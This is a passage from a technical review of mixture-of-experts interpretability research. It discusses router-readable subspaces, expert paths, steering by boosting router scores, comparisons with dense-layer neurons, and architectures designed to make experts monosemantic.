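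$$x = x_{\text{read}} + x_{\text{rest}}, \qquad x_{\text{read}} = VV^{\top}x, \qquad P\,x_{\text{rest}} = 0$$

Suppose a router scores two experts using the rows (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and the token vector is (3, 1, 5). The scores are 4 and 2. The readable part of the vector is (3, 1, 0), and the rest is (0, 0, 5). Changing the 5 doesn't change either score, but the selected expert receives the whole vector, including the 5.

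A router with $N$ experts can read at most $N$ directions of its input. That is 64 of 2,048 (about 3%) in OLMoE and 32 of 2,880 (about 1%) in gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues call the readable part the control signal and the rest the content. In six MoE models, they trained probes on each part to predict which expert has the highest router score in the same layer and in the next one.

| Part of the token vector | Accuracy for this layer's expert | Accuracy for the next layer's expert |
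|---|---|---|
| Readable by the router | about 99% | about 35% |
| The rest | about 67% | about 65–75% |

They infer that experts use the content at one layer to prepare the control signal for the next. They also found that a token's identity, language and position are encoded mainly in the content, especially in the middle layers. They think each router sorts tokens by some abstract function that changes from layer to layer.

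The split is exact, but the two parts differ greatly in size, which complicates the interpretation. The content part has at least 94% of the dimensions in all six models, so it should contain more information about almost anything, including the next layer's expert. Testing whether the readable part is unusually poor in surface features would require comparing it with a random set of directions of the same size, which Ye and colleagues do not report doing.

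They also report that the readable part changes much more between neighbouring layers than the content does. Most of this difference could arise even if the token vector stayed the same, because each router reads different directions. If two routers each read a random set of 128 directions out of 2,048, the numbers for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the readable parts of an unchanged vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.06, and the content parts about 0.94. The measurement is therefore good evidence that successive routers read different directions, which is all the argument for paths requires, but not that experts rewrite the control signal.

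### Three uses of the colon

Ye and colleagues define a token's path as its top-ranked experts across a range of layers, leaving out the other experts that also run. They plotted the paths of 500 colons through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Colons that marked a type in Python code (as in "a: int"), introduced a list, or separated hours from minutes followed visibly different paths. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a similar result for the word "bank", which used 86% different experts in contexts about rivers and about finance.

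The colon example shows that routing depends on how a token is used in its context. It is weaker evidence that detecting this requires a path rather than a single layer. When Athmaram and colleagues repeated the comparison, the three uses of the colon went to different experts in 26 of the 32 layers they examined, so one layer would usually have been enough to tell them apart. The example also doesn't show what else follows the same path as the colon in clock times.

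To see which tokens share a path, Ye and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b on about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text and grouped tokens that had the same top-ranked experts in layers 8 to 16. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for "fat", and a third contained brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. They describe these groups as typical of thousands of others.

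They then tested whether the grouping comes from the readable part of the vector. At each of the nine layers, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters three times: once by the readable part, once by the content and once by the whole vector. For each version, they grouped tokens that fell into the same cluster at every layer, and sampled 100 of the groups. At least 95% of the groups of each kind passed an automated interpretability check. Ten tokens from a group included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens when clustered by the readable part, 1.4 by the whole vector and 1.1 by the content.

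The content groups passed the check because a group of one word repeated ten times is easy to describe. The readable part's groups are more interesting because they combined different words and were still easy to describe. However, a random set of 32 directions might also lose most of the information about which word a token is while keeping some of its meaning. The groups also came from a clustering algorithm, not from the model's own routing. Ye and colleagues contrast unclear experts with clear paths, but they give no pass rate for tokens that share one expert in one layer. They report a number only for paths, and it was measured on a stand-in for them.

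### Do longer paths only divide tokens more finely?

A path through several layers can be specific to one topic even if each expert on it handles many unrelated topics. If a model assigned 3,200 topics evenly and at random to 32 experts in every layer, each expert would handle 100 unrelated topics. A given topic would share its expert with 99 others in one layer, but it would share its experts in two layers with only about three others, and in three layers with hardly any. Nearly every three-layer path in use would then handle a single topic. Coherent paths are therefore no evidence for coherent experts, since they are also to be expected if experts combine unrelated topics, as Lasy and colleagues believe. They too suggest that paths, or the sets of experts that run together, may be easier to interpret than single experts.

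The opposite danger is that a path becomes so specific that hardly any tokens share it. In *Path-Constrained Mixture-of-Experts*, Gu, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2026) recorded the top-ranked experts of 7.18 million tokens in a model with 24 layers and 16 experts per layer. They found 6,263,708 different paths. At least 5.3 million of these must have occurred exactly once, because there were too few tokens for more paths to repeat. About three-quarters of the tokens therefore had a path to themselves, which makes those paths trivially coherent.

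Seven million tokens can take at most seven million of the roughly $10^{29}$ possible paths, so the concentration in a tiny fraction of paths that Gu and colleagues stress was inevitable. The paths that recur are more informative. Some frequent paths carried mostly punctuation, and others carried names, expressions of time or verbs such as "said" and "explained".

Long paths can also nearly identify the token itself. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) trained a small network to predict a token from the experts that gpt-oss-20b selected for it in all 24 layers. It was right 63.1% of the time. A larger network that received the selections for 32 consecutive tokens predicted 91.2% of them correctly. Both networks used all four selected experts per layer, which give much more information than the top-ranked expert alone. Ye and colleagues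 partly avoid this problem by using nine middle layers. Some of their groups contain several distinct words, which shows that shorter paths do more than identify tokens.

A model may not need such fine distinctions. Gu and colleagues trained a variant in which neighbouring layers share a router, and after 5,000 of 400,000 training steps they restricted it to the 500 most frequent paths. Its average benchmark score was 48.86%, compared with 48.71% without the restriction. With only ten paths, the score fell to 46.22%. The experts could adapt to the restriction during the rest of training, so this does not show that an ordinary model relies on only 500 paths. But it suggests that much of the variety among millions of paths contributes little to performance.

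To test whether paths are more coherent than experts, an analyst needs token groups of equal size. The analyst could cluster the vectors of the tokens sent to one expert into groups as small as those for paths, then compare the two kinds of group for coherence and variety of words. As a second baseline, the analyst could leave the model unchanged and calculate which experts random router matrices would have picked at each layer. Any linear router tends to send similar tokens to the same expert, so these random paths would also group related tokens to some degree. Only the real paths' improvement over the random ones would be evidence that the trained routers organise tokens by function.

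### Forcing tokens onto a path

Grouping tokens by path describes only the inputs. Athmaram and colleagues tested whether a path also influences what the model writes. They built the path for religion by running words such as "prayer" and "scripture" through Qwen3-30B-A3B and taking the expert that most often ranked first at each layer. They forced tokens onto the path by adding a constant, usually 8, to that expert's router score in the middle layers. The router still chose the other seven experts. As a control, they gave the same boost to one randomly chosen expert per layer.

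In one experiment, Athmaram and colleagues forced colons that marked types in Python code onto the expert path for colons in clock times. The model then wrote strings of digits instead of types such as "float" and "int". Steering raised the share of digits in the output from 0.087 to 0.792, while a random path lowered it to 0.018. Athmaram and colleagues describe the steered result as a 44-fold increase over the random path, but the increase over the unsteered model was about ninefold. The path promotes digits more clearly than it promotes clock times, since one continuation was "188108824081", which is not a time of day.

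For religion, the researchers built the path from Chinese words and measured the probability of English ones, which rules out simple repetition of the words used to build it. On 60 neutral prompts such as "Let me tell you about", religion words became 7.1 times as probable as under a random path. The ratio was 12.4 on a second list of religion words that the researchers had not used before, but the text the model wrote hardly changed.

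Athmaram and colleagues suggest that digits reach the text because writing one digit makes another likely. When they steered only the first four of twelve tokens, the share of digits was still 0.60. It should have been at most about 0.4 if the later tokens had been unaffected, so digits do seem to persist. But digits and religion could also differ because the two steering effects differ in size. Steering raised the probability of religion words from 0.12% to 0.83% per token. At that rate, only about 15% of 20-token continuations would contain a religion word, even if the effect didn't fade.

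Forcing a concept's path had a strong effect for two of the nine concepts tested, religion and money, and a weak effect for law. It had no reliable effect for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time. Forcing the path for nature made nature words less likely and religion words more likely. The path that a concept's words tend to share therefore often does not promote those words.

### Expert identity and routing weight

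Adding 8 to an expert's score multiplies its weight, before rescaling, by about 3,000. In Qwen3, the top-ranked expert normally has a routing weight of about 0.42. Forcing raised this to about 0.96, which left 0.04 for the other seven experts combined. The intervention therefore both strengthens one expert and nearly silences the rest in each steered layer.

Two controls show that the choice of expert still matters. Athmaram and colleagues replaced the religion experts with others that ran about as often, and separately with others whose outputs were about as large. Religion words were 3.7 times as probable with the religion experts as with the first replacements, and 6.6 times as probable as with the second. The researchers also forced either the religion expert or a random one into the selected set at a range of weights. The probability of religion words rose from 0.25% to 1.4% as the religion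 expert's weight increased, and was 0.29% in the unsteered model. With a random expert, it never rose above the unsteered level.

The effect also depends heavily on the weight given to the expert. At a nominal weight of 0.42, typical of a top-ranked expert, religion words were 3.45 times as probable as in the unsteered model. On the second word list the ratio was 2.91, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no effect. At a nominal weight of 0.125, an equal share for each of the eight experts, the ratio was 0.95. The model then rescaled these weights, so the actual values were higher, at 0.55 and 0.27.

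A similar test with clock times suggests that the effect depends on more than the path. When the researchers added 6 to the intended experts' scores, those experts ranked first in every steered layer, so the path was complete. Increasing the boost to 8 left the path unchanged but raised the probability of clock-time tokens from 0.139 to 0.457. This threefold increase came from the weights, which a list of top-ranked experts omits.

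### Weak transfer to other models

The same method had much less effect in other models. The table shows how many of six concepts had their own path and how probable religion words became compared with a random path.

| Model | Concepts with their own path | Religion words, forced path relative to random path |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 6 | 7.1 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 6 of 6 | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 6 | 3.2 |
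| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 of 6 | 0.2 |

Athmaram and colleagues conclude that steering depends on whether a concept has its own path. Their figures don't support this well, since steering worked better in Qwen1.5-MoE, where only half the concepts had one, than in OLMoE, where all did.

Part of the difference comes from how models weight their experts. The weights of OLMoE's selected experts normally add up to about 0.4, and forcing an expert raised the total to about 0.98, which made the whole layer's output too large. At that total, forcing the clock-time path did not change the share of digits. When the researchers kept the total at its normal level, the share rose from 0.04 to 0.28. However, only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time, and religion words were no more probable than in the unsteered model. The unmodified OLMoE also assigned the steered text a very low probability, at 5.9 nats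 per token compared with 0.8 for its own text.

### From forcing to natural use

Forcing a path at unusually high weights doesn't show that the model relies on those experts when it writes about religion or the time without intervention. To test whether it does, Athmaram and colleagues removed one expert that the model had selected on prompts about religion. This lowered the probability of religion words by 0.26 percentage points more than removing a different expert did, with a 95% interval from 0.62 points more to 0.04 points less. When the comparison expert had an output of about the same size, the difference shrank to 0.09 points. The equivalent test on clock times had little chance of finding an effect, because the model's probability for the right kind of token was already 99.98%.

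These results are inconclusive because one expert in one layer is a small part of a path that spans sixteen or more layers, and other components may compensate for its loss. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the experts within every layer of an ordinary MoE model, its perplexity rose more than fiftyfold. Models therefore do depend on which experts run overall, but this experiment doesn't show whether they depend on any particular path.

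Interventions closer to normal operation are more informative. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports that suppressing one attention head in a Qwen model lowered the mean reciprocal rank of the correct answer by 29%. Forcing a single expert to run then recovered about half of the loss, bringing the score to 85% of its original value. The expert's output therefore helped with a task that the model normally performs, though the weight given to the forced expert may again have been unusual.

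*Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* reports a gentler intervention on three models working in languages other than English. Promoting the middle-layer experts that the models often use for English tasks raised scores by 1–2% across more than 15 languages. Promoting experts in other layers, or experts specialised in multilingual text, only hurt performance. Disrupting a model can easily make it write digits, but is unlikely to improve its reasoning in many languages. The gain is therefore good evidence that these experts are useful in normal operation, although their function is broad and shared across a group.

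For a single expert, the restoration experiment on Qwen3 comes closest to natural use, because Lu and colleagues restored expert 69's output at the weight the router gave it on the intact prompt. No comparable experiment exists for a path. To test one directly, researchers could remove the whole clock-time path at colons that the model routes along it without forcing. If the path does what its name suggests, the model should get worse at writing times but still be able to write Python types.

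## Whether parts of a dense layer would pass the same tests

Researchers have tested experts by labelling, removing, restoring and forcing them. The claim that experts differ from dense feed-forward layers also depends on how dense layers would do in such tests, but Herbst and colleagues did not label any part of a dense layer.

### A whole layer or an equal-sized block

An expert will almost certainly look more coherent than a whole dense layer, because a dense layer runs on every token and makes up a much larger share of its model. Each layer of OLMo-1B holds 1/16 of the model's feed-forward neurons, while each OLMoE expert holds 1/1,024.

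The tests would also need changes to work on a whole dense layer. Both the labelling and the attribution test compare an expert with others in its layer, and a whole dense layer has no other units in the layer to compare it with.

A block of dense neurons the same size as an expert also has neighbours, and an analyst can label it, attribute word scores to it and remove it in the same way. The result will depend on how the analyst chooses the blocks, and therefore on how much structure dense layers have.

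### What single dense neurons respond to

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe each neuron as a memory, with a "key" that detects a pattern in the input and a "value" that the neuron adds to the layer's output. They studied a ReLU model with 16 layers of 4,096 neurons, trained on Wikipedia articles. For ten random neurons per layer, annotators read the 25 sentence beginnings that activated the neuron most and noted any pattern that occurred in at least three of them.

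The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. For up to 3.5% of neurons in the upper layers, the word the neuron promoted most was the next word in the text that activated it most. The rate expected by chance was 0.0004%.

Descriptions of the individual neurons did not add up to a description of the layer. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the word the whole layer promoted most was not the top word of any single neuron. An expert also adds up many neurons, so it would be worth counting how often the same thing happens in experts.

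Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, studied neurons in newer dense models. A language model described each neuron and then used the description to predict when the neuron would be active on new text. In a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B, neurons scored 0.71 on average, or 0.77 when the study counted only the ten most active neurons for each token. Features from a sparse autoencoder scored 0.78. Neurons in an untrained model with random weights scored 0.68, so most of the score does not depend on what the model has learned. An untrained MoE model would be an equally useful baseline for expert labels.

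One of the researchers also inspected 50 random neurons from the same layer and found a clear pattern in only 14, compared with 15 out of 50 for the sparse autoencoder. Geva and colleagues accepted any pattern shared by three examples, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. By the stricter standard, most single dense neurons are hard to describe, as Herbst and colleagues assume. Groups of neurons could still be coherent, because neurons that are unclear individually may work together on one task.

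### Regrouping the neurons of older models

The first attempts to find experts inside dense language models relied on ReLU, which sets many neurons to exactly zero. In a version of T5-Large, an older model from Google, 90% of inputs activated fewer than 5% of the neurons. The researchers behind *MoEfication* used this sparsity to group neurons that tend to be active together. They gave each pair of neurons $n$ and $m$ a link of strength

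$$c(n,m) = \sum_{x:\; h_n(x)>0,\; h_m(x)>0} h_n(x)\,h_m(x)$$

and divided each layer into groups of 32 neurons so that most strong links fell inside a group. A small trained network then predicted which groups would be most active for each token, and the model skipped the others. The T5 models kept over 95% of their performance while using 10–30% of their feed-forward parameters.

This shows that a dense layer can skip most of its neurons on a given token, but it is weaker evidence that the groups have distinct functions. The table gives T5-Large's accuracy on three tasks when it used 20% of its neurons. "Ideal selection" means choosing groups by their actual activations, which requires running the whole layer first.

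| Grouping and selection | Sentiment | Inference | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 96.2 | 89.5 | 81.3 |
| Random groups, ideal selection | 95.9 | 87.3 | 80.0 |
| Co-activation groups, ideal selection | 96.3 | 89.1 | 80.8 |
| Random groups, predicted selection | 94.1 | 84.1 | 75.0 |
| Co-activation groups, predicted selection | 95.4 | 87.5 | 79.0 |

With ideal selection, random groups did almost as well as groups based on co-activation. Groups of 32 neurons are small enough that a selector can reach most of the important neurons even if the groups are arbitrary, which would be harder with groups of 1,024. Grouping by co-activation helped more when a network had to predict the active groups from the token. This suggests that the inputs activating such a group share something recognisable.

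*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* comes closest to the comparison the claim requires. The researchers divided each layer of a dense T5 model into 16 groups using the same method and compared them with the experts of Switch Transformer, a similar model trained with 16 experts per MoE layer. They measured how well each neuron's activation predicted the answers to 576 yes-or-no problems about word senses, facts and language tasks. For each problem, they took the best 1% of neurons in a layer and called a group functional if it held significantly more of them than expected by chance.

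The table gives the share of groups that were functional, with their concentration in brackets. A concentration of 2 means that functional groups held twice as many of the best neurons as they would if those neurons were spread evenly. The researchers counted the concentration as zero where no group was functional, which is why some values are below 1.

| Model and grouping | Word senses | Facts | Language tasks |
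|---|---|---|---|
| T5, random groups | 25% (1.2) | 6% (1.0) | 1% (0.2) |
| T5, regrouped neurons | 34% (2.0) | 21% (2.7) | 12% (3.3) |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 23% (1.0) | 5% (0.7) | 0.3% (0.1) |
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35% (1.5) | 26% (1.6) | 22% (1.6) |

Switch Transformer had more functional groups, particularly for language tasks, but those in T5 had higher concentrations. By this measure, regrouped dense neurons were about as specialised as trained experts. However, the regrouping gave T5 an advantage because it put neurons that behave alike into the same group, and such neurons tend to be good at the same problems. The boundaries between Switch Transformer's experts were set before training and not adjusted in this way. The categories are also broad, so a group that is functional for facts need not have one describable job.

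To test the causal role of the T5 groups, the researchers then split each layer into 96 groups, ranked them by how well their neurons predicted the answers to four language tasks, and added random noise to the top-ranked groups in the last four layers. Disturbing 10% of the groups in those layers, or about 3% of all groups, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to chance. Disturbing more than 6% of the groups did more damage than disturbing the same number of individually top-ranked neurons. The researchers inferred that the neurons in a group cooperate.

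The model clearly depends on these groups, but the harm was not selective, since accuracy also fell on five tasks that were not used in the ranking. The experiment compared the groups with individual neurons rather than with random groups of the same size, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the grouping.

### Specialised neurons in current dense models

SwiGLU neurons are seldom exactly zero, so the results for T5 may not carry over to current models. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (*ExpertWeaver*, 2026) tested two SwiGLU models, keeping only the half of each layer's neurons with the largest gate values, $\mathrm{Swish}(W_{\text{gate}}x)$, for each token. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 75.2 to 72.9 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 72.8 to 68.2 in Llama-3-8B. T5-Large lost less when it used only a fifth of its neurons, chosen by ideal selection. The comparison is rough because the T5 models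 had extra training on each task, but it suggests that SwiGLU layers separate less cleanly into active and inactive parts than T5's layers do.

Zhao and colleagues also recorded the gate values of neurons in Qwen2.5-7B on 48 tasks. Some neurons were highly active on every task, while others were active on particular tasks. Related tasks activated similar sets of these task-specific neurons. They measured specialisation by dividing the standard deviation of a neuron's activity across tasks by its mean. Specialised neurons were common in the middle layers, while neurons near the beginning and end of the model were mostly active on all tasks.

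This measure averages over the tokens in an example, so it can detect neurons that specialise in a kind of task but not neurons that perform a narrow operation. A neuron that closed brackets in every kind of text would appear universal. The lack of specialised neurons in the last layers therefore doesn't show that a dense model has no counterpart to OLMoE's bracket-closing expert.

The neurons that are always active are a problem for any division into equal blocks. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) also reports a small set of dense neurons that stay highly active across different tasks. If such neurons dominate a block's output, they can hide what its other neurons do. Zhao and colleagues and Pei and colleagues both put them into a shared expert before clustering the rest. In the conversion of Llama-2-7B, this method raised scores on a general exam by 5 to 7 percentage points over other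 grouping methods. The gain comes from the clustering and the shared expert together, so it does not show how much the clustering contributes.

The strongest evidence for selective parts of dense models comes from *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), which scored individual neurons instead of dividing layers into blocks. The study tested six dense models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks involving language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning or social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar prompts with different answers, such as two additions that differ in one number. The researchers estimated each neuron's importance by multiplying the change in its activation between the two prompts by how sensitive the answer was to that activation.

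They then took the most important 0.1% of neurons for one task and replaced their activations while the model did another task. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5% when they did not. The effect was most selective for language neurons, where replacing activations lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks from other domains. The same-domain and cross-domain drops were 32.0% and 3.0% for formal reasoning, 16.0% and 4.1% for physical reasoning, and 7.9% and 2.0% for social reasoning. Setting the activations to zero instead gave similar results.

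In all four domains, the average side effect was less than a third of the intended harm, the limit Salomone and colleagues set for groups of experts in Command A+. Their rule is stricter because it applies to the worst-affected subject, not the average. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that any group of dense neurons must do thousands of unrelated things. The important difference is that Han and colleagues searched all layers for neurons that affected a known task, whereas an expert is a fixed unit, and nobody chose its neurons to fit its label.

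Dense neurons can also support narrower functions. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 feed-forward neurons were enough to control whether a model made verbs agree with their subjects. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that many neurons in plain feed-forward networks specialised in one of 25 clusters of artificial inputs. Training can therefore specialise neurons for families of inputs without a router.

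### How OLMoE and OLMo-7B acquire facts

In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang and colleagues compare an MoE model and a dense model directly, using versions of OLMoE and OLMo-7B saved during training. They measured a neuron's importance as the increase in the log-probability of the correct word $w$ when they added the neuron's output to the residual stream $x$:

$$I(v) = \log p(w \mid x + \text{output}_v) - \log p(w \mid x)$$

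The output of a neuron inside an expert includes the routing weight. The test set contained 906 word pairs from 12 relations, such as countries and their capitals or words and their first letters.

The most important neurons were more stable in OLMoE than in the dense model OLMo-7B. Between 100,000 and 600,000 training steps, successive versions of OLMoE shared on average 25.3% of their most important 1% of feed-forward neurons, compared with 6.1% for OLMo-7B. Gains in importance were also more concentrated in OLMoE, where the 1% of neurons that gained most accounted for 48.9% of all gains, compared with 26.4% in OLMo-7B. Wang and colleagues conclude that OLMoE develops a stable core of important neurons early in training, while the important neurons in the dense model keep changing.

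The difference in concentration arises partly because only an eighth of OLMoE's neurons run on any token, while all of OLMo-7B's do. If the same experts ran on all the test prompts, 1% of an OLMoE layer's neurons would be 8% of those that could gain importance. Routing varies between prompts, which reduces this distortion, but many of the prompts share a template and may well use similar experts. Ranking only the neurons that ran would give a fairer comparison.

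Removing the top 1% of neurons harmed OLMoE less than OLMo-7B. The same counting makes this more notable, because 1% is about 10,500 neurons in OLMoE and 3,500 in OLMo-7B, although OLMoE's router would have skipped many of its removed neurons on any given prompt.

None of these measurements takes account of which expert a neuron belongs to, so the important neurons for capital cities might all sit in a few experts or be scattered over hundreds. The dense model could also have stable groups of neurons despite the turnover among individual ones. In T5, according to *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, the ranking of groups by ability largely settled after about 15% of training, while the ranking of neurons took about 75%. The study of OLMoE and OLMo-7B is therefore evidence that the two designs learn differently, but not that experts are more coherent than blocks of dense neurons.

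### A matched comparison

No published study has applied the tests that Herbst and colleagues used for experts to blocks of a current dense model. The experiment could use existing language models. An analyst could divide each feed-forward layer of OLMo-1B into eight expert-sized blocks, so that each block supplies an eighth of the neurons that process a token, as each active OLMoE expert does. The dense and mixture-of-experts models that Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 130 billion tokens would control better for differences in training, but that may not be enough training for experts to specialise.

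The analyst would divide each dense layer in two ways, by co-activation and at random. The link strengths from *MoEfication* assume that inactive neurons are zero, so a SwiGLU model needs a different measure. One option is the size of each neuron's contribution to the residual stream,

$$a_j(x) = |h_j(x)|\,\lVert w_j\rVert_2$$

The analyst would record each neuron's contribution on individual tokens and group neurons whose contributions rise and fall together into the same block. Neurons that are always active would get a block of their own. Averaging over whole texts would produce blocks that correspond to subjects and miss operations such as closing brackets.

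Each block would then need its own selection of tokens. Ranking all tokens by the length of the block's output, $\lVert F_b(x)\rVert_2$, and keeping the top eighth would give the block the same share of text as an average expert. Unlike an expert, the block also produces output on the other seven-eighths. The analyst should report how much of the block's total output comes from those tokens, because a label based only on the selected tokens doesn't describe that output.

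The same language model would label blocks and experts from the same kind of snippets. Negative examples for a dense block can come only from the seven other blocks in its layer, so those for an expert should also come from seven other experts instead of all 63. In the attribution test, the analyst would rank a dense block against the other seven in its layer and an expert against the other seven that ran, so either would come first by chance one time in eight.

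For the removal test, the analyst would measure how much removing a block or expert harms its labelled job and closely related ones. The analyst should compare blocks with experts whose outputs are similar in magnitude, since removing a larger output usually does more damage.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Experts clearly beat co-activation blocks in labelling, attribution and selective removal | The contrast holds for these models: experts are more coherent than dense blocks of the same size |
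| Co-activation blocks match experts on their selected tokens, and random blocks do worse | The contrast comes down to the size of the unit and the selection of tokens |
| Random blocks also match experts | The tests are too easy to establish coherence in either design |
| Co-activation blocks match experts in labelling but not in selective removal | Both can be described, but only experts have a selective effect that fits the description |

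The results for T5 and the selective sets of neurons in larger dense models suggest that co-activation blocks would do better than random blocks. It is harder to predict whether they would match experts. Han and colleagues needed only 0.1% of a model's neurons for each task, whereas this experiment would assign every neuron to a block, including many with no clear role.

Poor results for the blocks would also leave open whether dense layers are modular in some other way. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for functions in subspaces, which are sets of directions that can each combine many neurons. By removing different subspaces from language models, they could disrupt syntax and meaning separately, even though the two relied on overlapping neurons. Dividing the neurons into blocks would not separate such functions. Experts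 could therefore be more coherent than any block of dense neurons even if the dense layer also had separable functions.

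## Models designed to give each expert one job

Developers train ordinary MoE models to predict text efficiently, so any coherence in their experts is a side effect. Other researchers have tried to make experts coherent by shrinking them to a single neuron, building them from shared parts, restricting where they can write their output, and controlling which text trains them.

### Experts with a single neuron

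Ternovtsii and Bilak, in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained models with 1,024 one-neuron experts in each of eight layers. For a token vector $x$, expert $i$ contributes

$$g_i\;\mathrm{Swish}(a_i \cdot x)\; b_i$$

where $a_i$ is the direction that the expert reads and $b_i$ the direction that it writes. Such an expert has rank 1, which means that its output lies along the same line whatever the input. On this ground they call the experts "monosemantic by construction".

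The construction guarantees that each expert writes along one direction, but that direction need not have a single meaning. It can raise the scores of several unrelated words, and unrelated inputs can all have a large dot product with $a_i$. Every neuron in a dense layer also writes along one direction, and many of those neurons are polysemantic. Ternovtsii and Bilak read the ten words that each of their 8,192 experts promoted most and classed about 15% of the experts as clear specialists, such as one that promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier". They classed about 65% as moderately polysemantic. The rest either handled very common tokens and formatting fragments or responded to one concept and promoted another.

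The router gives each expert a position in a 64-dimensional space, projects the token vector into the same space, and selects the experts with the highest cosine similarity. An analyst can steer the model by moving a token towards an expert's position. Moving tokens towards the expert for time words made those words more likely on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. The median increase was 56% for place words, and for six other categories it ranged from 3% for social words to 71% for emotional words. But moving a token changes its similarity to every expert in the layer, so these effects don't come from the chosen expert alone.

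Blocking an expert is a more specific test. Blocking the time expert lowered the probability of time words by 33.7%, and blocking a place expert lowered that of place words by 23.2%. Blocking experts for numbers and for connectives such as "moreover" changed almost nothing, because the router seldom selected them on the test prompts. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak control because only about 12 of a layer's 1,024 experts run for each token, so a random expert would seldom have been running. When Ternovtsii and Bilak replaced the direction that a place expert writes, place words became 45.8% less likely and results on control prompts did not change.

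These experiments remove a single labelled expert and test the ability its label describes, which nobody has yet done for OLMoE's bracket closer. The tests confirmed the label for two of four categories. But the models have at most 84 million parameters and trained for about 14 passes over the same Wikipedia articles. Jha and colleagues found that repeated data can make a model depend more on individual experts, so larger models trained on fresh text may behave differently.

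The cosine router makes experts easier to find, but steering also works without it. In a version with an ordinary linear router, steering towards a geographic expert raised the probability of place words by 293%.

### A quarter of a million experts built from shared parts

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, give each layer 262,144 experts. Storing that many separate networks would take too much memory, so they assemble experts from parts. In the simpler of their two versions, a layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can join any second half:

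$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b_i) + c_j$$

Here $\sigma$ is the activation function, and $b_i$ and $c_j$ are learned constants. The router scores the two sets of halves separately and multiplies the scores to get each expert's weight. In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, each first half has 16 neurons, so the whole layer has 8,192 neurons, the same as a layer of OLMo-1B. Each expert shares its first half with 511 others, so the experts are much less independent than their number suggests.

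Park and colleagues tested whether they could remove knowledge by subject. They sorted exam questions into 14 subjects and assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other. By their counts, about 32% of the model's 1.57 million experts were assigned to a subject. They then removed each subject's experts, between 11,045 and 118,407 at a time, and compared the damage with that from similar interventions on other models. The table shows their results averaged over the 14 subjects.

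| Model | Parts removed | Accuracy lost in the subject | Accuracy lost in other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Experts assigned to the subject | 2.7 points | 0.2 points |
| OLMoE | Most active experts for the subject | 4.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Dense Llama-style model | Neurons assigned to the subject | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |

Removal was more selective in Monet, but its effects were small and some may be noise. Accuracy in mathematics fell from 25.3% to 22.2% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%. The drop in engineering was six questions out of 145. Removal also lowered accuracy in closely related subjects. When the biology experts were removed, accuracy fell by 4.7 points in biology and 1.9 in health. The drop in health was 40% of the drop in biology, which exceeds the one-third limit on side effects that Salomone and colleagues set for families of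 experts.

Park and colleagues also tried suppressing sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2. Average accuracy across subjects fell by about four points, whichever subject's features they suppressed. Inserting the autoencoder caused nearly all of this loss, before they suppressed any features. The comparison therefore provides little evidence of how selective the autoencoder's features are.

A version of Monet trained on code gives much clearer results. Removing its Python experts, 3.6% of the total, reduced the share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts from 31.6% to 1.1%. The largest loss among the five other programming languages was 2.9 percentage points. Five of the six languages would pass the one-third limit, and JavaScript would narrowly miss it at 34%. Programming languages may be easy to separate because they have distinctive vocabulary and syntax. Arabic was also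 easy to separate in Command A+, an ordinary model.

Each of these removals involved thousands of experts, so they don't show what any single expert does. As evidence about single experts, Park and colleagues list the tokens with the highest routing scores. One expert responds to "Bay" in "Bay Area" and another to "Bay" in "Bayesian". They label the first "Bay Areas", but seven of its ten strongest examples are the word "Water" in names such as "San Diego County Water Authority". They acknowledge that they have not tested descriptions of single experts quantitatively.

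### Sparser neurons inside each expert

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, start from the observation that an MoE layer is equivalent to one wide layer in which most neurons are off. Their design, MoE-X, turns off more of them. Its experts use ReLU, and its router favours experts in which few neurons would fire. To avoid running every expert first, the router estimates the number of active neurons from the expert's weights:

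$$\text{active neurons} \approx D\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sum_i \mu_i x_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2 x_i^2}}\right)$$

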